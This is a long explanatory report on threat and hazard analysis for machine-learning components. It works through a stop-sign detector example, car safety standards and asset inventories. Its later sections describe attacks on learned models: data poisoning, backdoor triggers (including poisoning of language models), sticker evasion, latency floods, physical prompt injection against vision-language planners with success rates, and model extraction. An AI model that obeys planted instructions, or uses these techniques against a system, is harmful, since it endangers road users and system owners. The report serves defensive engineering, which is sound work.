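# Threat and hazard analysis for machine-learning components

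## What threat and hazard analysis is, and what machine learning changes

Threat and hazard analysis means listing the ways a product could hurt people or lose something of value, and writing requirements to address each one, before the product goes into use. Hazard analysis in the narrow sense covers accidents, such as those caused by broken parts, driver error or bad weather. Threat analysis covers deliberate attempts to make the product fail or to take something from it. Both produce a written record, usually a set of tables, that a second engineer or an outside assessor can review row by row.

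Threat and hazard analysis gets harder when the product contains a machine-learning (ML) component. An ML component is a part whose behaviour is learned from data, together with the code that feeds it and reads its output. The encompassing system is the whole product that contains the component, such as a car with a sign detector.

### A stop-sign detector and the vocabulary

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, describes an automated car that reads road signs. Its chain for stop signs runs like this:

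camera → image pre-processing → stop-sign detector → object database → decision module → brakes

Pre-processing evens out the light, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame. It can also reject a frame that is too dark or comes from a damaged sensor, and the car can then go into a safe state. The detector draws a box around each object and labels it with one of the sign types in the car's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the car has to work. The object database combines these detections with information from other channels and tracks where each object is. The decision module uses the database to choose an action, and the brakes carry it out.

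An *asset* is anything of value that an attack or failure can damage. The detector's assets include its training photographs, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its input images and its detections. A *threat* is a way in which someone could deliberately damage an asset, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that the detector mislabels it. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets someone carry out a threat. The sticker attack works because a small change to the sign's surface can change the label the detector gives it.

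In safety analysis, a *failure mode* is a particular way in which a component or asset fails to do its job. Hawkins's examples include missing an object, detecting one that is not there, and putting one in the wrong place. A *hazard* is a state of the system containing the component that can lead to harm, such as a car entering a junction without stopping at the sign. *Harm* is what may result, such as a collision if another car is crossing. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), the vocabulary of the first edition of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, limits harm to physical injury or damage to people's health. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the broader term "losses", which also covers wrecked property, lost reputation and leaked data. Threat analysis needs this broader meaning to cover events such as the theft of a model's weights, which does not injure anyone.

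A *safeguard* is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk, such as rejecting dark frames. A *requirement* states what the system or a part of it has to achieve, such as a minimum detection rate. A *trace link* is a recorded connection between two items, such as the junction hazard and that detection rate. *Coverage* means that every hazard or threat has requirements that would, if met, reduce its risk to an accepted level. If the team has written requirements about missed signs but none about false detections, coverage fails, because a car that brakes for an advertising board may be hit from behind.

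Leveson and Thomas's rule is that a hazard names the whole system and an unsafe condition. Analysts often write "missed stop sign" in the hazard column, which Leveson and Thomas treat as a mistake because a missed sign is only one possible cause of the hazard. The car can also drive through the junction without stopping because the brakes respond late, or because the object database, which has finite capacity, discarded a sign that the detector had found. An analyst who starts from the missed sign may never consider either cause.

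"Threat" also has several meanings. In this report, a threat always involves intent. Some definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, cover any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, and NIST's *threat source* entry includes situations that trigger a vulnerability by accident. The phrase "threat model" has drifted further in research on frontier AI systems, where it appears to mean roughly what safety engineers call a hazardous event, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Two teams can therefore produce "threat lists" that have little in common.

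### The same junction, by accident or by attack

Suppose the car has just run a stop sign. A memory fault may have corrupted the image, or someone may have put stickers on the sign to mislead the detector. Low sun may also have washed the sign out. In that case the detector has a *functional insufficiency*, a limit in what it can do that causes unsafe behaviour although every part works as built, and the sun was the *triggering condition* that exposed it. The danger to anyone in a crossing car is the same in all three cases.

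Automotive standards cover these causes separately. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies and explicitly excludes both ISO 26262 faults and cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), or ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. An engineer who follows only one of these standards will have an incomplete account of the junction.

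Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, ran both a safety analysis and a security analysis on one camera-based perception module. They organised both around five known limitations of deep neural networks, and each limitation appeared in both analyses. For example, one limitation is poor generalisation, the tendency to fail on inputs unlike the training data. It appears in the hazard table as a collision after the car fails to detect something in unfamiliar conditions, and in the threat table as an attacker deliberately putting an unfamiliar object in front of the car. The three researchers based the risk ratings on their own judgement, but the overlap between the analyses does not depend on those ratings.

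Threat analysis and hazard analysis are kept separate mostly because likelihood works differently in them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, makes the usual distinction that safety limits unacceptable physical risk, while security guards against deliberate compromise. Unlike fog, an attacker looks for the detector's weak spot, so a failure that testers would meet once in a million random frames may be the first thing an attacker tries. A team can use weather records to estimate how often fog will occur, but it has no comparable data for sticker attacks.

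### Two mappings

The record of all this comes down to two mappings. One runs from asset to threat to requirement:

| Asset | Threat | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A-1: images that reach the detector | T-1: someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that the detector misses it | R-1: the detector shall find stop signs that carry stickers at no less than a stated rate |

The other runs from hazard to requirement:

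| Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| H-1: the car enters a junction without stopping at a stop sign that applies to it | R-2: the detector shall find stop signs on the car's path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where one stands within 80 metres |

R-2 is a slightly shortened version of Hawkins's requirement, and the row about stickers is an illustration. The labels contain the trace links. Leveson and Thomas put theirs in brackets, linking each hazard to the losses it could cause and each constraint to the hazards it prevents. T-1 should also link to H-1, because stickers are another way the hazard at that junction could arise.

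These two rows show that a hazard can have a trace link and still not be covered. A detector could pass R-2 comfortably on clean signs but fail R-1. Even if it passed both, the car could still run the junction if the database dropped the sign. H-1 therefore also needs a requirement on the database, and probably one on the brakes.

### Where the methods came from

These methods are older than the machine-learning components engineers now apply them to. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, date safety engineering techniques to the 1950s. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upward from each part's failure modes to their effects, goes back slightly further, to US military procedures of the late 1940s. The British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which applies guide words such as "no",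 "more" and "late" to each flow in a plant, in the 1960s. Software security adopted systematic lists much later, when two Microsoft engineers proposed STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, in 1999.

The traditional techniques still reflect their origins. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), they are good at finding hardware failures, problems in physical processes and parameters that drift out of range, but weaker on software behaviour and how people use a system. ISO 26262 has similar origins. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles, and its first edition came out in 2011, before learned perception was common in cars.

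### Where learned components break the pattern

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) identifies places where a learned component does not fit that first edition. The deepest problem it finds is with specification. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify each component fully and check each refinement against the level above. In conventional software, an assessor can trace H-1 to a requirement, then to a design, then to particular lines of code. A learned detector has a set of training examples instead of a specification, and no such set is complete. Training fits the model to those examples as well as the algorithm can, but it does not check anything, so the hazard may still not have been dealt with.

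Some of the links between hazards, requirements and implementation still hold for machine learning. Salay and colleagues point out that a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete and can trace to a hazard. Engineers can also specify what the training data must contain and verify the data against that. But they cannot trace the requirement to the weights, because there is no line of code for "red octagon" to inspect. Some functions may be impossible to specify fully, even in principle. Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like, though partial rules help. For example, if a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, software can reject some false detections. A stop sign is easier to specify because regulations fix its shape and colour, but they do not fix how it will look through a wet lens at dusk.

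The 2011 edition specifies 75 software development techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of those 34 do not apply to a learned component at all. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network. Many techniques do still apply, particularly those that treat the unit as a black box, but most of the highly recommended ones among them are for the lower safety levels, where less is at stake. This analysis also applies only if the learned part is a separate unit, as the stop-sign detector is. Some cars use a single network that goes from camera image to steering command, so they have no separate detector to which engineers could attach R-2. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage such designs.

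ISO 26262's definition of a hazard was also too narrow, because it included only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A detector blinded by low sun is not malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. Neither is a driver-assistance system that works so well that the driver stops watching the road, an example Salay and colleagues use. ISO 21448 later covered hazards caused by functional insufficiencies.

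A second difference is that engineers expect an ML component to be wrong some of the time. They can hope to remove a given bug from conventional code, but an ML model has an error rate. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that learned perception will never be perfect and that the rest of the system has to allow for its errors. The causes it lists include gaps in the training data, wrong labels and accidental correlations. For example, one system relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

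Errors don't occur at random, which makes the error rate harder to accept. Learning methods get a low average error partly by doing worse on rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The National Academies show photographs of stop signs in ordinary and harsh conditions, and note that a system trained on the ordinary ones would struggle with the rest. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in an automatic braking system, whose learned pedestrian detector can fail when clothing, light or weather changes.

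Suppose a detector misses one frame in twenty, and the car gets ten frames in which to notice a sign. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss all ten frames for about one sign in ten trillion. But misses can cluster. Fog that hides a sign in one frame also hides it in the next, so in thick fog the detector may miss all ten frames nearly every time. The average error rate can be the same in both cases, so analysts also have to identify the conditions under which errors occur.

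Researchers disagree about whether existing failure analysis applies to ML. Salay and colleagues hold that it does. They accept that ML has some faults of its own, such as a bad training set, but argue that its failures are nothing new, because the component gives a wrong output for some input, as most failing software does. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that FMEA and similar techniques belong to hardware, which fails at random, and cannot measure or uncover the systematic failures of ML. Both positions seem partly right. The list of failure modes transfers well enough, and "missed, false, misplaced" is a useful start for any detector. But giving each failure mode one fixed rate wrongly treats the detector as hardware that wears out, like a relay.

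A learned component may also need to be analysed again each time it is retrained. Salay and colleagues note that retraining, even on the same data, can produce a model with quite different internals, so parts of an earlier safety assessment may no longer hold. Retraining is also hard to avoid. The National Academies describe roads as an open world in which new kinds of vehicle and object keep appearing inside the ODD, and conclude that developers need a standing process for detecting them, collecting data and retraining.

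Finally, a product that uses machine learning often depends on data and models that its makers did not produce. Conventional software also uses outside libraries, but an engineer can at least read the source code of many of them. A team building a sign detector may buy photographs, pay a contractor to label them, and start from a network that another organisation trained on images the team has never seen. All of these affect what the car does at the junction. They also give an attacker a way to interfere long before the car is on the road. One threat that Pavlitska and colleagues list is an attacker uploading manipulated images to a training dataset so that the network later behaves incorrectly in particular situations. A parts list that covers only the components in the car, from the camera to the brakes, would omit that dataset.

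## Setting the boundary and listing the assets

The makers of the stop-sign detector have to settle what they are analysing before they can list what they have to protect. ISO/SAE 21434, the car-cybersecurity standard, puts this step first, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026). Engineers define the "item", the component or components that perform one function of the vehicle, sketch its architecture and surroundings, and fix its boundary. They then identify its assets, the property of each asset that needs protection (confidentiality, integrity or availability), and the damage that losing that property would cause. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists six more activities after asset identification, so an asset that the team overlooks at this stage is likely to stay overlooked.

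For an ML component, the team first states the system's purpose, then diagrams how data flows from collection to use, marks where data or control passes from one party to another, and lists the assets at each stage of the life cycle.

### Purpose, diagram and boundaries

The detector's purpose is to find the stop signs that apply to the car's path, anywhere in the ODD, and report their positions to the object database early enough for the car to stop. The analysis can therefore leave out speed-limit signs, but it has to consider the brakes, because they affect how early the report must arrive. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises teams to focus mainly on what they develop or directly connect to, and to split up any system they can't cover in a two-hour meeting.

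Threat modellers usually draw a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* lists its elements as processes, data stores, data flows, external entities and trust boundaries. For the detector, training is a process, the image archive is a data store, and the labelling contractor is an external entity. The diagram has to extend well beyond the car to cover the detector's development. In the sketch below, ‖ marks each point where data passes to or from another party.

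supplier's images → pre-training → base network ‖ training

photo supplier ‖ image archive ‖ labelling contractor ‖ training set → training → validation → released weights ‖ car

street scene ‖ camera → image pre-processing → stop-sign detector → object database → decision module → brakes

car ‖ field images → image archive

The last line is easy to forget. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) compares the pipelines that data scientists use for research with those that keep a model in service. Data scientists typically run a research pipeline by hand on one machine, with a fixed dataset, and finish with a trained model and a report. A production pipeline also retrains the model on fresh data and monitors its performance. A team that copies its diagram from the researchers' set-up will omit the route by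 which new images reach the next version of the detector.

A diagram can also be accurate but show something other than what the analyst needs. The design may show the contractor fetching images through a controlled portal, while in practice someone sends a drive by courier. In *Diagrams and Clarity (Threat Model Thursday)*, Adam Shostack (2026), a security consultant who wrote the handbook *Threat Modeling*, separates whiteboard sketches from diagrams of the design, of the system as built and of the system as operated. He recommends stating the kind of diagram in its title, with a date and version.

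The second edition of Shostack's handbook, whose official publication date is 2 February 2027 (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Threat Modeling*), has a new chapter on boundaries. Shostack (2026) describes the chapter in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*. He replaces the term "trust boundary" with "boundary" because some students got stuck on what "trust" meant. He also notes that people use "boundary" for three things: a conceptual location, the policy that should hold there, and the technical system that enforces the policy.

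It helps to write down the location, the policy and the enforcing system for each ‖ in the sketch. Where labels come back from the contractor, the location is the upload folder, the policy might be that the contractor may change labels but not images, and the enforcing system could be a script that compares image checksums. At the camera lens, the policy is that only the highway authority alters road signs, but nothing technical enforces it, so anyone can cross that boundary by putting stickers on a sign.

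The boundary on a diagram is only a line that someone drew. Shostack (2026), in *Diagrams versus Models (Threat Model Thursday)*, contrasts this with a formal model, in which each element has attributes, such as the account it runs under, that software can use to work out where the boundaries are. Recording an owner for every element of the detector's pipeline would let software find boundaries in much the same way. Someone has to build and maintain such a model, though Shostack expects language models to reduce the work.

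A case in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) shows why the exact position of each step matters. The system predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Data loggers at the stations sign their readings, which then pass through the energy company's systems to an outside platform that trains the model. The company adds the labels after the loggers have signed the readings, so the signatures don't protect the labels. A diagram with a single box called "training data" would hide this gap in protection.

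### Stages that a supplier performs

Mauri and Damiani divide the life cycle into data management, model learning, tuning, deployment and maintenance. A team that buys its base network does only part of the data management and model learning, but the supplier's images still belong on the team's asset list.

The team usually can't inspect the supplier's systems. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid propose recording assumptions at the boundary instead. For each outside asset, the team writes down what an attacker could have done to it before it arrived, and why the team believes the attacker could have done no more. For the base network, the team might write that an attacker could have contributed images to the supplier's collection but could not have altered the weights after release, because the file matches the supplier's signed checksum.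 The team can reuse the entry for another product that uses the same network if someone checks that the reasons still hold.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept several grounds for trusting an asset, including provenance records, the producer's reputation, and wide use and study of the asset. Wide use seems the weakest, because thousands of users can confirm that a base network recognises objects well without any of them testing for a hidden response to a particular sticker.

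### Two inventories

Mauri and Damiani group assets into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. They list the items in three of these. Data has eight, from the requirements and raw data to held-out test cases and the model's inferences. Models has six, including pre-processing algorithms, learning algorithms and the trained model. Artefacts has four, including the model's architecture and hardware design. They don't list items for actors, processes or tools, so the team has to identify those itself.

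Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use eight types instead: inputs, outputs, output details (extras such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, validation or monitoring criteria, validation or monitoring results, and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that are chosen by developers rather than learned from data). Many of their examples come from chatbots and software agents, so a vision team will need to adapt some of them. The paper's examples of validation criteria repeat those for inputs, apparently by mistake, but its later sections show that the term covers things like data-quality rules and performance thresholds.

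The six categories suit a team listing its own pipeline for the first time, because they cover people and tools, such as the labelling contractor and the training library, which the eight types leave out. The eight types suit a product with many bought parts. They stay the same from product to product, so a team can describe an outside dataset or network in the same terms as its own and compare the list with published attacks. They also include confidence scores and validation results, which are missing from Mauri and Damiani's tables.

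Validation results are an asset to protect because they show an attacker where the model fails. Suppose the detector finds 97% of stop signs overall but only 60% when low sun shines through a wet lens. An attacker who has only the car must discover this by trial, but one who also has the results table can choose a junction that cars approach heading west, wait for a wet evening, and may need only a small sticker to make the detector miss the sign. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make this point about biases and corner cases in general, and note that developers increasingly hand validation to outside specialists and tools, which exposes the results to more parties.

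The results need protection against tampering too. Developers use them to choose hyperparameters and decide what further data to collect, so someone who inflates the wet-lens figure can stop the team from fixing the weakness. The team can't simply lock the table away, because the safety assessor has to read it.

### An asset list for the detector

The list below draws on both inventories and keeps the label A-1 from the earlier table. C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

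| Asset | Stage | Who holds it | Protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-1: images that reach the detector | use | car | I, A |
| A-2: images behind the base network | pre-training | network supplier | I |
| A-3: weights of the base network | pre-training | network supplier, then team | I |
| A-4: road photographs | collection | photo supplier, team | C, I |
| A-5: boxes and sign labels | labelling | contractor, then team | I |
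| A-6: altered copies of photographs made during training | training | nobody; they exist only in memory | I |
| A-7: training code, libraries and hyperparameters | training | team, outside developers | I |
| A-8: validation and test images | validation | team, outside testers | C, I |
| A-9: pass criteria, such as 95% of frames within 80 metres | validation | team | I |
| A-10: results for each road and weather condition | validation | team, outside testers, assessor | C, I |
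| A-11: weights of the released detector | release and use | team, every car | C, I, A |
| A-12: pre-processing code, with its rule for rejecting dark frames | use | car | I, A |
| A-13: detections sent to the object database | use | car | I, A |
| A-14: confidence scores | use | car | C, I |
| A-15: field images and monitoring records | maintenance | car, team | C, I, A |

Two rows would be easy to miss. One is the rotated, darkened or otherwise altered copies of photographs that developers often train on (A-6). Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that teams rarely save or review these copies, so a list compiled from the files on the server would omit them. The other is the pre-processing code (A-12), which contains no learned weights, but Mauri and Damiani cite attacks that work through the resizing step alone. The training photographs also remain at risk after release, even though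 no car stores them, because the weights retain traces of them.

The table could have had far fewer rows or far more, depending on how finely the assets were divided. The standard's own lists are fine-grained. In the headlamp example that Marques and colleagues adapt from ISO/SAE 21434, each row is a single kind of message with its own consequence. One asset is the lamp-on request, which needs integrity because a forged message could switch the lights off at night and cause the car to hit a tree. Another is the information about approaching cars, which needs availability because the headlamp stays on low beam without it.

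A workable rule is to split an asset when different parties hold its parts, when the parts need different protection, or when losing them does different damage. Labels get their own row because the contractor can change them without touching a photograph. Photographs from Leeds and Lyon can share a row unless they come from different suppliers. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give another reason to split by party, which is that an attacker who controls one part usually has weaker control over the whole. For example, a supplier of a tenth of the photographs can add to the training set but can't read the rest. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues keep their eight asset types for comparison with known attacks and leave the finer parts to each team, so an extra column naming the type would give the detector's table both levels of detail.

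Microsoft's *Security Briefs* would exclude some rows of the asset table, because it restricts digital assets to things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny to their owner. It warns against counting elements of the diagram, such as a web server. Bitton and colleagues list fifteen assets, most of which are steps or stores in the pipeline, such as data extraction, the model repository and performance monitoring. They chose these because they were extending software that traces an attacker's path from component to component. ISO/SAE 21434 allows a component to be an asset, but Microsoft's narrower test seems better for a table that people have to review.

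The team has no rule for deciding when the list is finished. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat modeling the Dread Pirate Roberts way* (2014) illustrates this with a scene from *The Princess Bride*, in which two men planning to storm a castle forget to mention that they have a wheelbarrow. Other inventories can help the team remember assets it has missed. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) includes experiment-tracking databases, dashboards and audit logs. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) sorts assets by technical layer, from access keys and datasets to servers and firewalls, which suits the staff who run the training machines.

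The asset list also needs updating over time. *SecMLOps* (2026) has a team identify assets during planning but choose its model and data sources only during design, so the first version of the list can't name the base network. Mauri and Damiani call asset identification an ongoing task because the technology keeps changing.

### Whether to start from assets at all

Shostack thinks most teams should not begin with a list of assets. Shostack (2014), in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, quotes his handbook: "There's no direct line from assets to threats". He argues that talking about assets yields, at best, a list of things to look for in a model of the software, so the team might as well start by building that model. The team will still need a method for finding threats afterwards. He grants that assets help to rank threats, but ranking comes later. The word "asset" is also ambiguous,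 and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Assets, Again* gives it three meanings: things you want to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones to either. The post recommends that teams start with the question "what are we working on?"

His main example is a retail bank, where the obvious asset is money and the general ledger is the only place where it really moves. But nearly every system the bank has deployed, from the website to the tax calculator, can reach the ledger. An analyst who lists them all ends up with a model of the bank's software, and making the list takes extra work because people who understand the business processes have to help. Similarly, almost everything in the development line of the sketch can affect the detector's weights, so a list of those things would more or less repeat the sketch.

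In a review, Gunnar Peterson accepted the software-first approach for software companies but thought it worked less well for banks, supply chains and healthcare companies. For these businesses, he wrote, starting from accounts and confidential data involves more of the organisation and makes it easier to connect threats to business losses. Shostack replied that the starting point depends on who is doing the analysis, and that people who know the software should start with it.

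Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give other reasons for starting with assets. If a team starts from a catalogue of attacks, it has to review the whole product again for each new attack, and it needs to see inside every system involved, including the supplier's. A record of what an attacker could do to each asset can be reused when a new attack appears. Specialists can also contribute to this record without knowing machine learning. For example, a hardware engineer can report that a certain fault lets someone change the weights while the detector is running, and others can work out what that makes possible. The researchers still recommend combining the two approaches.

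The Intel researchers make a good case against starting from attacks, but Shostack proposes starting from a model of the system. Their procedure goes through the pipeline stage by stage before naming any assets, so it also needs something like his diagram. Neither side offers a measured comparison; Shostack argues from consulting experience and the Intel researchers from worked examples.

An asset inventory would show what is missing from a diagram that covers only the car. A diagram that runs from data collection to use leaves out less, but it may still omit the validation results, which people tend to email as a report. For the detector, it therefore seems best to draw the diagram first and then check it against the eight asset types.

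Analysts can also start with the threats and work back to the assets. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), which describes the standard shortly before its publication, lists deriving assets from threat scenarios as one of three suggested methods. For example, working back from T-1, the sticker attack, leads to the street sign, which the carmaker doesn't own and neither inventory includes.

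## The threats that machine learning adds

Once the team has listed its assets, it can work out how someone might attack each one. Ordinary attacks still apply. For example, a thief with a stolen password can copy the detector's weights as easily as any other file. Machine learning adds attacks that work through the data a model learns from, the inputs it receives and the answers it gives.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on predictive models such as the sign detector partly by what the attacker has to control. The attacker may need to control some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the inputs during use or the source code. Some attacks require only sending the model queries and reading its answers. This classification fits the asset table well because the table already records who holds each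 asset.

### Attacks before release

*Data poisoning* means inserting or changing training data so that the model learns something wrong. The attacker needs access to the road photographs (A-4) or their labels (A-5) during collection or labelling, and the damage appears once the car is on the road. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies poisoning as an attack on integrity only, while Vassilev and colleagues also list it under availability. An attacker who wants the detector to ignore stop signs is attacking its integrity, while one who wants to make it useless for every sign is attacking its availability.

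The amount of data an attacker needs varies greatly. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) added a faint pattern to each class of training image, so that the network learned the patterns instead of the signs. Its accuracy on clean German road signs fell from 99.90% to 10.6%. But when they left 5% of the training images clean, accuracy stayed above 90%. An attacker who supplied only a tenth of the photographs therefore could not ruin the detector this way. Training on greyscale, recoloured and inverted copies brought accuracy back to 96.05%, even with every original image altered.

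An attacker can make a model fail on one class by changing a small share of its training labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a network to identify vehicles by sound and relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars. The network then misclassified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such an attack because it can fall by no more than the attacked class's share of the data. If stop signs make up 3% of the labelled objects, a classifier that gets every one of them wrong loses at most three percentage points of overall accuracy.

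That limit follows from arithmetic and holds for any classifier, but Dahme's other figures need caution. The training set had only about 182 trucks, so the 48 changed labels were roughly a quarter of them. One of the larger tests reportedly changed 192 truck labels, which is more than existed. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on poisoned object detectors in military use, also argues that results for classifiers do not carry over directly to detectors. It adds that thorough testing will reveal a class that fails completely. The stop-sign detector would fail R-2, its requirement to find signs in 95% of frames, unless the same contractor had also mislabelled the test images (A-8).

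A *backdoor* is harder to find by testing. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a particular sticker, so tests on ordinary images won't detect it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs during use. An attacker can also plant one through the training code (A-7), particularly if the team outsources the training.

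*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) tested a backdoor outdoors, with traffic cones as the trigger. It worked in 57% of 100 images taken by day and night on closed roads, a lower rate than in simulation. Artificial rain, blur and occlusion reduced the rate to between 45% and 49%. *CIS-BA* (2025), whose backdoor can make a detector label other objects as stop signs, reports that the attack works only if more than 0.9% of the training data is poisoned, which is over 900 images in a set of 100,000.

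A backdoor can also do harm without changing any label. *ShrinkBox* (2025) describes a backdoor that shrinks the boxes a detector draws around cars. The detector is part of a driver-assistance system that estimates distance from the height of the box, so a box that is too small makes the car ahead seem further away, and a collision warning may come too late. The stop-sign detector has the same weakness if the car judges distance by the size of the sign.

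The third route is a *tampered third-party model*. The attacker alters the supplier's images (A-2) or the base network's weights (A-3) before the team receives them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned web images.

An attacker may need to poison only a tiny fraction of a large dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant a backdoor that ruined the output of language models at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The paper concludes that the number of poisoned documents matters and the percentage does not, whereas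 *CIS-BA* gives its threshold as a percentage. The models and attacks differ too much to settle which measure matters for a sign detector, so the team shouldn't treat any percentage of untrusted images as safe.

This also limits what a signed checksum can do. A supplier that unknowingly trained on poisoned images would sign the result all the same.

### Attacks on the detector in use

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The sticker attack, T-1, is an example. The attacker needs only to reach the sign, and typically designs the stickers using a freely available model, hoping they will also fool the car's model.

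Attacks on traffic sign recognition that work in research papers often fail on real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four recent car models. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model used to design the attack. Only two worked, and both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three trials. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that proposed the attacks. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had released the code, and they drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, so the figure may not hold on ordinary roads.

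Part of the explanation seems to be that three of the four cars remembered a detected sign until they had driven past it, even after the researchers had hidden it for a minute. Such a car has to detect a sign only once, so an attacker who wants to hide one has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. Stickers that hide a sign half the time would therefore fail, while a fake sign that the car recognises half the time would succeed. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that the attacks fooled has it and the car without it resisted all of them.

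For a car that remembers signs, the team should therefore add the threat of someone putting up a fake stop sign, which T-1 does not cover. The hazard is also different, because the car brakes where it does not need to.

Some attacks slow inference down, which reduces availability. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, find that many of these attacks share a mechanism. The attacker supplies an input that creates far more intermediate work than usual, such as hundreds of spurious bounding boxes that a later stage has to process. One image of normal size can be enough, whereas an ordinary denial-of-service attack needs a flood of requests. The final answer may still be correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss the attack.

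*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on recordings of real driving, using a computer designed for vehicles and robots. Each pixel value was changed by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. The detectors ran no slower, but the tracker, which matches objects from one frame to the next, had many more detections to handle. With the main tracker, total processing time rose by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47, depending on the detector, and the system still met every 33-millisecond deadline. With either of two other trackers and pixel changes four times as large, total processing time rose to more than 13 times normal and the system missed every deadline. The attacker in these tests had complete knowledge of the detector and could alter the camera image digitally, which is far more access than an attacker using stickers has.

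Limiting the number of detections that reach the tracker largely restored its speed but also discarded some genuine detections. In the stop-sign car, the object database does the tracking. Too many false detections could delay the report of a stop sign, or a limit meant to prevent the delay could discard the sign's detection. Either way, the car may enter the junction without stopping.

*Prompt injection* applies only if a component follows instructions written in ordinary language. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model treats the text as a command. The stop-sign detector can't follow instructions, but a car might use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, as its decision module. Text on a roadside poster could then directly influence the car's actions. The asset is still the camera image (A-1). The attack mainly damages integrity, although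 Vassilev and colleagues also list prompt injection under availability and privacy.

Measured success rates for physical prompt injection vary widely. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 5,670 trials in which three models planned a robot's movements with a written note in the robot's workspace. The note succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The models differed mostly in how often they complied after mentioning the note in their reasoning. GPT-4o complied in 76.7% of those cases and Qwen3-VL-32B in 20.7%. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% in its real-world tests. A larger model may not help, since the larger of the 12 models tested in *Devil in the Lens* (2026) were generally easier to fool. Newer models have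 since replaced many of these, so a team should run its own tests on the model it plans to use.

Security consultants don't expect a complete fix for prompt injection. Cheah (2026) argues in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* that the attack exploits the model's intended ability to act on ordinary language, and that defenders can offer only statistical assurance against it.

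### Attacks that extract information

In *model extraction*, the attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to train a copy. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security-training company CyberDefenders, describes a 2020 case in which Microsoft's own red team copied an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. The team found inputs that the copy handled wrongly and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

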